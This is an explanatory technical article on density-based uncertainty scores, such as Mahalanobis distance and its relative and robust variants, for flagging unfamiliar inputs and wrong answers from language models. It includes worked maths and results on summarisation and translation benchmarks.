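# Density-based uncertainty scores for text generated by language models, and their limits

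## What is a density-based uncertainty score meant to tell us?

A density-based uncertainty score is a number, computed from vectors inside a language model, that is meant to show how far to trust the model's output. To build one, a researcher runs a collection of texts (the reference set) through the model, records the resulting vectors, and fits a probability density to them, usually a Gaussian. A new text whose vector falls where that density is low gets a high uncertainty score. The method belongs to uncertainty quantification, the branch of machine learning that estimates how reliable each prediction is. Researchers first applied it to image classifiers in 2018, then to text classifiers, and by 2022 to models that write text. On these models, the scores are good at flagging inputs unlike the reference set but much worse at flagging wrong answers to ordinary questions. Most of the direct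 evidence comes from open models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters.

### Tokens, vectors and two kinds of probability

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, often the most likely, and the program adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Nothing in this loop checks whether the model has the fact a question asks for, so the model produces a continuation either way. Researchers call the continuation a hallucination when neither the given context nor the knowledge expected of the model supports it.

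A language model uses a stack of layers to turn a prompt into probabilities. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the ones before it. In models of this size, the vectors have a few thousand entries. A hidden representation is the vector for one token at one layer, or an average of such vectors over a text. Similar texts tend to have representations that are close together, so it makes some sense to check whether a new text's representation is in an unusual region.

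Two quite different numbers can come out of all this, and they are easy to mix up. One is the probability the model gives its own text. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, the sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36, their product. This product gets small for long answers even when each token is probable, so people also use perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which here is about 1.41. The two measures can rank answers differently. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each have a sequence probability of 0.12 and a perplexity of 1.11, while a single token at 0.5 has a sequence probability of 0.5 and a perplexity of 2, so the longer answer looks less certain by sequence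 probability but more certain by perplexity.

The other number is the density of the text's hidden representation under a distribution that the researcher fitted. The model never uses this density. Fitting the distribution to a different reference set changes every density but leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. The score also depends on which part of the text is represented. A score that uses only the prompt's vector is the same for every answer, so it cannot separate a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

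### Three questions for one number

*LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library of uncertainty methods, includes a chat window that displays a confidence figure beside each answer, which gives users some warning when the text is fluent but false. A system can also use the uncertainty score automatically. In selective generation, it shows an answer only when the score is low enough and sends the remaining queries to a person or a stronger model.

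People want a density-based uncertainty score to tell them at least three different things, namely whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the model is undecided, and whether the answer is wrong. Any one of these can be true without the other two. If the reference set consists of English trivia questions, "Name a river in France" is familiar, but the model may well split its probability between the Loire, the Seine and the Rhône, all of which are correct. A request to translate a clause from a lease is unlike anything in the reference set, yet the model may translate it confidently and well. A question about a minor poet's birthplace resembles the other trivia questions, but the model can give a confident wrong answer.

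Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguished between such questions for classifiers, mostly of images. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the reference set. In one test, they trained a classifier only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it pictures of dogs. The classifier had never needed the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs' vectors landed among the cats'. Mahalanobis distance, the most common density-based score, measures how far a vector lies from the centre of the reference vectors, scaled by how much those vectors vary in each direction. It separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case (here a dog) scores higher than a random negative case (a familiar image), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is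 perfect separation.

Scores based on the classifier's probabilities can mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones, and the reverse. Many images in ImageNet, a standard photo collection, show several objects, and the classifier spreads its probability over several labels that all apply. Although these images are familiar, the scores separated them from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only around 0.6. Li and colleagues found the reverse error in a text classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, with 96.3% accuracy on its own kind of data. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar sentence pairs also accepted more than 95% of pairs from a different collection. That collection uses the same three labels, so the classifier's confident verdicts may still be correct, but they don't show that the source has changed.

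A density that fits familiar inputs better does not always detect unfamiliar ones better. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the fitted curve matches the familiar one perfectly and each input is scored by how low its density is, the AUROC is about 0.86. If the fitted centre is moved far to the left, the curve describes the familiar data badly, yet the AUROC rises to about 0.92, because the score now ranks inputs by how far right they lie, and the unfamiliar inputs tend to lie further right. Li and colleagues use this example to argue that a density for the familiar data alone can't settle whether an input came from a different distribution, since that also depends on what the other distribution looks like. In practice nobody knows this in advance, which is a reasonable argument for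 using plain density anyway.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, as with the French rivers, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) ties hallucination closely to epistemic uncertainty. *LM-Polygraph* warns that density-based methods capture only epistemic uncertainty and so may miss ambiguous questions that resemble the reference data. Together, these claims suggest that a density-based score should catch hallucinations.

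The weak point is that "what the model lacks" covers two different situations. A model may have little experience with a whole kind of text, which plausibly moves its hidden representation into a low-density region. Or it may lack one fact needed to answer a familiar kind of question. In that case, there is no obvious reason for the representation to move, so we have to measure whether it does.

### Grading a score by what it throws away

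AUROC works for any yes-or-no property, including whether an answer is wrong. For selective generation researchers mostly report a second measure, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which follows what happens as a system discards its most uncertain answers. The recipe, as Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, describe it, is to reject the most uncertain answer, take the average quality of those that remain, and repeat. One then compares the area under the resulting curve with the area for random rejection and the area for a perfect ranking:

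$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Take four answers, two right and two wrong, and a score that rejects them in the order wrong, right, wrong. The quality of what remains goes like this:

| Answers rejected | This score | Perfect order | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
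| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.5 |

The score gains 0.167 over a random order, and a perfect order gains 0.292, so the PRR, the ratio of the two gains, is about 0.57. Joining the points with straight lines before taking the area would give 0.45. Such details matter a lot with four answers but hardly at all with a couple of thousand. The AUROC of the same ranking is 0.75, because the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in three of the four pairings of a wrong answer with a right one.

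Kang and colleagues give the range of PRR as 0 to 1, but the formula allows negative values, and one of the methods in their own results has a PRR of −0.024. In the example above, a score that ranked both right answers as the most uncertain would get −1. A negative value is a valid result, and it means that discarding the answers rated most uncertain left a worse set than discarding answers at random.

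PRR has an advantage over AUROC for summaries and translations, where an answer can be partly good, because it can use a graded quality measure directly. AUROC needs a cut-off between right and wrong, and Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, complain that researchers have set it fairly arbitrarily, which makes results hard to compare between papers. However, any faults in the quality measure also affect PRR. For example, ROUGE-L, which counts overlapping words, gives a high score to an answer that differs from the correct one only by a "not".

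### Where the idea came from

An image classifier ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw scores into class probabilities summing to 1. Those probabilities can be very high for a picture unlike anything in training, provided the picture lies far from the boundary between two classes. To address this, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the classifier's hidden representations instead. They fitted a Gaussian to each class's representations, with a separate centre for each class and a shared covariance, and scored a new image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre. Up to constants, that distance is the negative log-density under the nearest class's Gaussian.

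The reason for using Gaussians is that if each class forms a Gaussian cloud and the clouds share a covariance, the correct class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. The converse doesn't hold, since a softmax classifier doesn't force the clouds to be Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues said only that they "might" be. When Lee and colleagues assigned each image to its nearest centre, they got about the same accuracy as the original classifier, which is decent evidence that the clouds are at least compact and well separated.

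The method became known for its detection results. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, it caught 90.9% of foreign images while passing 95% of familiar ones, compared with 45.6% for the previous best method. Part of the improvement came from additions to the plain distance. Lee and colleagues measured their effect in a test with CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar images and pictures of house numbers as the foreign ones. The top softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.899, the plain distance 0.939, and the previous best method 0.967. Adding a small perturbation to each image and a weighted combination of several layers raised the new method's AUROC to 0.991. Much of what later papers carried over to text is the plain distance.

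*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) then applied the distance to text classifiers in dialogue systems, where a user may make a request that the system does not handle. Mahalanobis distance beat ordinary Euclidean distance by a wide margin. A version that ignores the classes and fits one Gaussian to all the data was less affected when training data was scarce.

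Spotting foreign requests is still a test of detecting unfamiliar inputs. A good recent test of detecting wrong answers comes from Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*. They studied classifiers that read clinical notes, not models that generate text, and let the classifier abstain on its most uncertain cases. Their measure uses the same normalisation as PRR, over the first half of the rejections. For predicting deaths in hospital, the per-class Mahalanobis distance scored 0.37 and one minus the top class probability scored 0.38. For assigning diagnosis codes to hospital stays, they scored 0.26 and 0.25. On outpatient records from a large European city, the distance scored −0.06, while the class probability measure scored 0.40.

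The same study includes Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. It scored best on hospital deaths, at 0.49, but did worse than random on the diagnosis codes. Scores that combine density with class probability were the most consistent, ranking first or close to first on all three of these tasks. According to the study, none of the methods can guarantee that a wrong prediction gets a high score. Classification is also the easier setting for density scores, since it has a fixed list of classes and a Gaussian can be fitted to each.

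### What made it attractive for text generation

The appeal is mostly cost. The model computes its hidden representations anyway, so once someone has fitted the Gaussian, scoring an answer takes a single pass and a little matrix arithmetic. The rival families ask for more, in one way or another:

- Sampling methods have the model answer the same question several times and treat disagreement as uncertainty, which multiplies the running cost.
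- Self-checking methods ask the model whether its answer is true, or how sure it is. They inherit its biases, and often need a further pass.
- Trained classifiers on hidden states learn to predict errors from examples, and need labels that say which past answers were correct.

Token probabilities take as little compute as density-based scores and need no reference set, so they are the baseline that density-based scores must outperform. Density-based scores also require access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial service do not normally have.

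Papers differ on whether density-based scores count as "unsupervised". Kang and colleagues list Mahalanobis distance among the methods that need no training, while Vashurin and colleagues mark it as needing training data. Both descriptions are fair, because the method needs reference texts but doesn't need anyone to label answers as correct or incorrect. The absence of those labels is the relevant sense of "unsupervised" when comparing it with a trained classifier.

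With a classifier, the reference set was easy to choose because the training set was available and every example in it was relevant. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied the approach to summarisation and translation, both to detect unfamiliar inputs and to help decide which outputs to show. The choice is harder with a general-purpose language model, whose training data is enormous and usually not public, so researchers use a small, specific set instead. Vashurin and colleagues, for example, set aside 1,000 training examples from each dataset in their benchmark. "Familiar" then means similar to those 1,000 examples, and that similarity may have little to do with what the model was trained on or can answer correctly.

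## How is a hidden representation turned into a score?

Turning a text into a density-based score requires choosing which reference texts to use, whether to represent the input or the output, which layer's token vectors to use, how to average them into one vector (pooling), and what kind of density to fit. Some of these choices can change which of two texts gets the higher uncertainty score.

### From a text to one vector

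Ren and colleagues could take their reference texts from the data they had trained on. They used 10,000 BBC articles with their summaries for a summariser, and 100,000 English–French sentence pairs for a translator. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) worked with general-purpose models in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* and used 1,000 examples from each task they tested.

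Even access to the full pre-training data might not help much. Vazhentsev and colleagues point out that a model probably does badly on parts of that data, so text can resemble it and still be poor. They have the model answer a set of training prompts and fit the density only to tokens from answers whose measured quality exceeds a threshold. A person or an automatic measure must first grade the answers, so the score depends on correctness labels.

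The next choice is whether to represent the input or the output. Ren and colleagues used encoder–decoder models, in which one stack of layers (the encoder) processes the input and another (the decoder) produces the output. For an input of $M$ tokens and an output of $L$ tokens, they averaged the final-layer vectors of each stack:

$$z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} h_i \qquad\qquad w = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} g_i$$

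The encoder produces a vector $h_i$ for each input token $i$, and the decoder produces a vector $g_i$ for each output token $i$. A Gaussian fitted to the input vectors $z$ gives an input score, and another fitted to the output vectors $w$ gives an output score. The input score is available before the model writes anything, so a system can reject a request without generating an answer. The output score is available only after the model has written an answer, but it can differ between two answers to the same prompt. It also depends on the input, because the decoder computes each vector from both the input and the words so far.

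Most current language models are decoder-only, so a single stack handles both prompt and answer. In these models, an input score averages over the prompt's tokens and an output score averages over the answer's tokens. Agnimo and colleagues used an output score. One can also compute an output score for any existing answer by feeding it to the model with a prompt and recording the vectors at the answer's positions. Agnimo and colleagues did this for one dataset, in which human annotators had already marked the hallucinations in a fixed set of answers.

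Researchers agree less about which layer to use. Ren and colleagues used the final layer, and Vashurin and colleagues recommend it too. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite evidence that middle layers may suit decoder-only models better, and that the best layer varies with the task. But trying every layer and keeping the best one requires correctness labels, which the method is supposed to work without.

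Pooling averages a text's token vectors before scoring, while the alternative is to score every token and average the scores. Pooling makes texts of different lengths comparable, but one strange token among 200 hardly changes the average. Pooled vectors also vary more for short texts. If token vectors varied independently, an average over 5 tokens would have five times the variance of an average over 25, and a short answer would tend to land far from the centre just because it is short. Tokens in the same text are far from independent, so the real effect is hard to guess, but it is a reason to check any density-based score against answer length.

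### The Mahalanobis distance

Suppose there are $n$ reference vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, each with $d$ entries. Fitting a Gaussian to them means computing their mean $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, a $d \times d$ matrix that records how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \qquad\qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \mu)(h_i - \mu)^T$$

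The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new vector $h$ is then

$$\text{MD}(h) = (h - \mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$$

Strictly speaking this is a squared distance, though most papers in this area drop the word. Its link to density comes from the formula for a Gaussian:

$$-\log p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{MD}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

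$$\text{MD}(h) = -2\log p(h) - \log|\Sigma| - d\log 2\pi$$

The last two terms are the same for every text, so MD is twice the negative log-density up to a constant. Ranking texts by MD is therefore the same as ranking them by how low their fitted density is.

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, with mean $(0,0)$ and covariance $\text{diag}(4,\,0.25)$, so the standard deviation is 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The point $(2,0)$ scores $2^2/4 = 1$, and the point $(0,1)$ scores $1^2/0.25 = 4$. The second point scores higher even though it is closer to the mean in ordinary distance (1 unit rather than 2), because it is two standard deviations away in a direction where reference texts vary little, while the first point is only one standard deviation away. The fitted density at $(2,0)$ is about 4.5 times the density at $(0,1)$.

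MD also gives high scores to unusual combinations of ordinary values. If two entries each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, then $(1,1)$ scores about 1.05 and $(1,-1)$ scores 20. Each entry of $(1,-1)$ is normal by itself, but the two entries almost always rise and fall together in the reference texts.

For vectors that follow the fitted Gaussian, the average MD equals the number of dimensions, so with 4,096 entries an ordinary text scores around 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. The raw number therefore means little to a user. Vashurin and colleagues describe several ways to convert uncertainty scores to a scale from 0 to 1. One is to take the share of held-out texts with a higher score. Another is to sort held-out answers into bins by score and take the average quality in each bin. The binned version is easier to interpret, but it needs graded answers.

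### Subtracting a background

Some properties of a text may push its vector outwards whatever the task is. To cancel these, Ren and colleagues used the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD), which subtracts the MD to a second, broader collection of texts:

$$\text{RMD}(h) = \text{MD}(h) - \text{MD}_0(h)$$

Here $\text{MD}_0$ uses the mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ of this background set. For the summariser, Ren and colleagues used C4, a large collection of English web pages, and for the translator a collection of English–French sentence pairs from the web. Writing $p$ for the reference Gaussian and $p_0$ for the background Gaussian, and applying the formula above to each, gives

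$$\text{RMD}(h) = 2\log\frac{p_0(h)}{p(h)} + \log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

The second term is again the same for every text, so RMD ranks texts by the log-ratio of the two densities. A text scores high when the background density at its vector is much higher than the reference density.

Suppose the background in the two-dimensional example has the same mean and a covariance of $\text{diag}(4,4)$. The table adds a third point, $(4,\,1.2)$, and a variant of RMD that takes square roots before subtracting.

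| Point | MD | Background MD | RMD | RMD with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| (4, 1.2) | 9.76 | 4.36 | 5.4 | 1.04 |

Both Gaussians have a horizontal variance of 4, so horizontal displacement cancels in the RMD and only the vertical entry counts. A text at $(10,0)$ would have an MD of 25 and an RMD of 0. RMD is meant to cancel displacement in this way, but Agnimo and colleagues note that a text far from both collections can get a small score. RMD may therefore miss a text that is bizarre by any standard.

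Ren and colleagues suggest reading a negative RMD as a sign that the text is relatively close to the training domain and a positive one as a sign that it is not. This is only a rule of thumb, because the constant term shifts the RMD at which the two densities are equal. In the example the constant is $\log 16$, so the densities are equal at an RMD of about 2.77, and at an RMD of 0 the reference density is already four times the background density. No point in the example can have a negative RMD, not even the centre of the reference cloud. The constant therefore makes a fixed cut-off at zero unreliable, but it doesn't affect rankings.

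Agnimo and colleagues checked the formulas in the code of *LM-Polygraph*, which much of this research uses, and found that its MD includes a square root. The root doesn't change how MD ranks answers, but it can change how RMD ranks them, and the resulting RMD is no longer a log-ratio of two Gaussians. In the table, the point $(4,\,1.2)$ is more uncertain than $(0,1)$ under the original RMD formula but less uncertain under the version with roots. Two papers can therefore report "RMD" for the same model and the same answers but rank those answers differently.

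For output scores, Ren and colleagues fitted the reference Gaussian to human-written summaries and translations, and the background Gaussian to outputs that the model produced from background inputs. They used model outputs because most web pages lack a summary, and generating one avoids the need for paired data. Their other reason is that a model working on unfamiliar material tends to produce defective text, which sharpens the contrast with the good human examples. For example, their summariser, trained on BBC articles, sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". If the background contains many outputs like this, another such output will lie close to the background and far from the reference set.

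The contrast also mixes subject matter with authorship, since the reference outputs differ from the background outputs in both. A good summary from the model may lie slightly towards the background just because a model wrote it. This probably does limited harm to rankings, because every scored output comes from the model and so shifts in a similar way.

### The link to a classifier

With a reference set and a background set in hand, one could skip the densities and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Ren and colleagues tried this as well, and their appendix works out how it relates to RMD. Suppose half of all vectors come from each set. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a vector $h$ came from the background are

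$$\log\frac{P(\text{background} \mid h)}{P(\text{reference} \mid h)} = \log\frac{p_0(h)}{p(h)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{RMD}(h) + \text{const.}$$

If the two Gaussians also share one covariance $\Sigma$, the squared terms in $h$ cancel, and what remains is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{background} \mid h)}{P(\text{reference} \mid h)} = (\mu_0 - \mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} h + \text{const.}$$

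This has the same form as logistic regression, a standard classifier that computes log-odds as a weighted sum. RMD estimates a separate covariance for each set, so it can also represent curved boundaries. In the two-dimensional example, both clouds have the same centre, so the weights $(\mu_0 - \mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}$ are zero and the classifier can do no better than chance, while RMD separates the clouds by their spread.

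Logistic regression has the advantage that it doesn't require each collection's representations to be Gaussian or a covariance matrix to be inverted. Each text is labeled only by the collection it came from, so, as with RMD, nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong.

### Fewer texts than dimensions

The formula for MD uses $\Sigma^{-1}$, which doesn't exist when $\Sigma$ is estimated from 1,000 reference texts and the vectors have 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models with 7 billion parameters. After subtracting their mean, 1,000 vectors can vary in at most 999 independent directions. The estimated variance is exactly zero in the other 3,097 directions, and MD divides by the variance. Texts in general surely do vary in those directions, but 1,000 texts are too few to show it. A full covariance matrix of this size has about 8.4 million separate entries to estimate, and the 1,000 vectors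 contain only 4.1 million numbers.

Two standard ways to avoid dividing by a zero variance give different scores. A pseudo-inverse ignores every direction with zero estimated variance. A ridge instead adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction, which gives displacement in those zero-variance directions a very large weight.

Imagine that all the reference vectors lie in a plane, with a variance of 1 in each direction within it. Text A lies in the plane, 2 units from the centre. Text B lies directly above the centre, 0.1 units off the plane. This is how they score:

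| Method | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | 4 | 0 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 3.96 | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.001 | 4.00 | 10 |

Changing a single numerical setting makes Text B go from looking perfectly typical to looking far more unusual than Text A. Vashurin and colleagues and Agnimo and colleagues both use 1,000 reference examples per dataset and write $\Sigma^{-1}$ in their formulas without explaining how they obtain it when the covariance has no inverse. So when MD does badly in one of these benchmarks, the scores alone can't show whether the cause is the use of density or the handling of the empty directions.

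The fit also loses all information about the reference texts themselves. With the pseudo-inverse, and as long as the 1,000 vectors really do span 999 directions, every reference text has exactly the same MD:

$$\frac{(n-1)^2}{n} = \frac{999^2}{1000} \approx 998$$

The most typical text used for the fit and the strangest one both score 998, so held-out texts are needed to find out what a normal score looks like. Logistic regression has a similar problem. In 4,096 dimensions it can perfectly separate almost any two groups of 1,000 vectors, including two random halves of the same collection, so it needs a penalty on large weights to learn anything useful.

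More data helps, but a lot is needed. With 5,000 texts in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix can be inverted, but for Gaussian data the result overestimates the true inverse by a factor of about 5.5 on average. The errors are worst in the directions with the least variance, which MD weights most heavily. Ren and colleagues had 100,000 reference sentences for a translator whose vectors had 512 entries, which reduces the average overestimate to about half a per cent. Their results may not carry over to a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,000 reference texts.

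### Robust density estimation

Robust density estimation (RDE) computes a Mahalanobis distance too, but it first shrinks the vectors and then protects the fit from outliers.

The shrinking step is a form of principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the reference vectors vary most. RDE typically uses kernel PCA, which first replaces the vectors with their similarities to one another, under a chosen similarity function, and so can capture curved patterns that ordinary PCA would miss. If this reduces the vectors for 1,000 texts from 4,096 dimensions to, say, 50, their covariance matrix has an ordinary inverse.

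A drawback of PCA is that it discards the low-variance directions, where MD is most sensitive. In the two-dimensional example, ordinary PCA with one component keeps the horizontal axis and drops the vertical one. The point $(2,0)$ still scores 1, but $(0,1)$ now scores 0, so their ranking reverses. Whether this makes the score less useful depends on whether the discarded directions contain signal or mostly noise. With few reference texts, many of them probably contain mostly noise.

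The minimum covariance determinant protects against outliers. This method looks for the subset of reference vectors, of a given size, whose covariance has the smallest determinant, which is roughly the tightest cloud. It then computes the mean and covariance from only that subset. Suppose the reference values along one dimension are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 30, the last perhaps from a corrupted file. The ordinary mean is 5 and the variance is 152, so a new text at 8 has an MD of only 0.06. The tightest five values are the first five, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2.5, which give the new text an MD of 25.6.

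The method assumes that most of the reference set is clean and that the outliers are mistakes. If a fifth of the reference texts are legitimate but of a rarer kind, such as chemistry questions in a general quiz, the method may well leave them out and then treat every future chemistry question as unfamiliar.

### Mixtures and kernel estimates

A single Gaussian has its highest density at the mean, even if no text lies there. Suppose the reference set is half news summaries and half programming answers, and along one dimension their vectors cluster around −5 and 5 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both groups has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. A text at 0, which resembles neither group, gets an MD of 0, the lowest possible, while a typical programming answer at 5 gets 0.96.

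A Gaussian mixture fixes this by adding up several Gaussians, each with its own weight $\pi_k$, mean and covariance:

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

The uncertainty score is then $-\log p(h)$. With one component per group, it is about 13.4 for the text at 0 and 1.6 for the programming answer, so it correctly ranks the text at 0 as more uncertain. Vazhentsev and colleagues' study of medical texts includes a mixture with one component for each class. Open-ended text has no classes, so a researcher has to pick the number of components and let an algorithm find the clusters. Each component also needs its own covariance, and splitting the 1,000 reference texts equally among ten components would leave only 100 to estimate each one, which worsens the shortage of data.

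Kernel density estimates drop the assumption of a fixed shape altogether. They place a small bump $K_b$ of width $b$ on every reference vector and average the bumps:

$$\hat{p}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_b(h - h_i)$$

Kernel density estimates assume that the kernel width is right and that the reference texts are dense enough for nearby ones to be informative. High dimensions make this difficult. If vectors have 4,096 independent Gaussian entries, each with a variance of 1, nearly every pair is between 87 and 94 units apart, so a new text has no close neighbours and no very distant ones. Entries of real hidden representations are correlated, which reduces the problem, though it is hard to say by how much.

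The medical study includes a score of this type, which divides a measure of disagreement among nearby class labels by the kernel density. The score rises when a text is in a sparse region or when similar training texts had conflicting labels. Label disagreement has no direct counterpart in text generation, because the training examples have no class labels.

Ren and colleagues also tried a score closely related to the kernel estimate, the distance from a new vector to its $k$-th nearest reference vector. Following earlier work on images, they rescaled the vectors and set $k$ to 1,000. With 10,000 reference texts, this score is the radius around the new vector that contains a tenth of the reference set, which is quite a coarse notion of "nearby".

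### What a score costs

*LM-Polygraph* rates density-based methods as low in both computation and memory, and the arithmetic supports this. For a vector with 4,096 entries, MD takes about 17 million multiplications, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion to produce a single token. Scoring an entire answer therefore takes about 1/400 as much computation as generating one more token. RMD doubles that, which is still very little. The inverse covariance takes up about 67 megabytes per layer at 32-bit precision.

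Kernel methods instead compare each new text with the reference vectors themselves, so they have to keep those vectors in memory. For 1,000 reference texts, this takes less memory than storing a full covariance matrix. For 100,000 texts, with 4,096 entries per vector, the vectors take up 1.6 gigabytes, and the method has to search through them for every answer. Kernel PCA, and therefore RDE, also has to keep the reference vectors.

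Getting hidden representations and suitable reference texts is harder than getting enough computing power, and RMD also requires a background collection. Output scores based on the model's own writing also require generating an answer to every reference prompt first. The fitted mean and covariance describe the vectors of only one version of a model, so a team that fine-tunes its model has to run all the reference texts through it again.

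## Do the scores detect unfamiliar inputs, and do those inputs get worse answers?

Density-based scores detect inputs from a new source very well in summarisation and mostly well in translation. Whether these inputs get worse answers depends on how unfamiliar they are. A summarisation model trained on news does badly on chat logs, but a translation model can do just as well on a slightly different kind of news. Among inputs from a single source, the scores are only weakly related to answer quality.

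### Telling BBC articles from other text

Ren and colleagues produced the founding result for text generation. They fine-tuned the summariser PEGASUS, an encoder–decoder model, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with very short summaries. They then gave it texts from five other collections and measured how well each score separated those texts from held-out BBC articles.

Two of the collections, CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom (which draws on 38 publications), are near shifts because they also contain news. The far shifts are personal stories from Reddit, forum discussions (ForumSum) and chat dialogues (SAMSum). To check this grouping, Ren and colleagues compared sequences of up to four words in each collection with those in the BBC training data. On a similarity scale where identical sets score 100, held-out BBC articles scored 7.3, the two news collections 6.2 and 5.3, and the other three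 between 1.2 and 2.8.

These are the AUROCs for distinguishing each collection from BBC articles. The classifier in the last row is the logistic regression that separates reference vectors from background vectors.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
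| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Perplexity did badly on the near shifts. Its AUROC on CNN/DailyMail was 0.424, which is below chance, so the summariser tended to give its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles higher probabilities than its summaries of BBC articles. Stock phrases such as "All images are copyrighted" may be part of the reason, since a model can easily give a common phrase a high probability. Ren and colleagues also ran the model ten times with random parts switched off and averaged the perplexities, but this raised the AUROC only to 0.497.

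The choice of density-based score matters for news but hardly at all on the far shifts, where every score comes close to perfect separation. On CNN/DailyMail, subtracting the background raised the input score's separation from 0.651 to 0.828, and using the output instead of the input raised it to 0.958. Ren and colleagues suggest that repetitive or irrelevant summaries stand out in the output score. If that is right, some of the output score's success on CNN/DailyMail comes from defects in the summaries rather than from the unfamiliar articles.

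The classifier has the best AUROCs on news, but it gives near and far shifts about the same scores. RMD scores for the news collections fall between those for the BBC articles and the dialogues, and this ordering matters a lot for predicting quality.

Ren and colleagues also tried to find which parts of a text make it unfamiliar. They removed each sentence from an article in turn and recorded how the score changed. In an article with tweets mixed in, the tweets raised the score and the main text lowered it. This is only one example, but it shows how someone could check whether a high score comes from the article itself or from stray text around it.

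### Legal text and the translator

The translator was a smaller model that Ren and colleagues trained on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a translation competition. They tested it on nine other collections. In the table below, word overlap is the percentage of distinct word sequences in a collection that also occur in the training data, averaged over lengths of one to four words. They computed it from 1,000 examples sampled from the collection and 1,000 from the training data. BLEURT automatically scores a translation from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a human translation.

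| Collection | Word overlap | AUROC of input RMD | Translation quality (BLEURT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training domain | 8.3 | – | 0.674 |
| Law | 7.7 | 0.389 | 0.781 |
| News discussions 2015 (development set) | 5.1 | 0.866 | 0.664 |
| News 2014 | 4.9 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| News discussions 2015 (test set) | 4.6 | 0.863 | 0.671 |
| Medical | 4.3 | 0.840 | 0.643 |
| IT | 4.0 | 0.959 | 0.588 |
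| Koran | 2.8 | 0.957 | 0.491 |
| Film and TV subtitles | 2.8 | 0.969 | 0.552 |
| Reddit comments | 2.5 | 0.943 | 0.565 |

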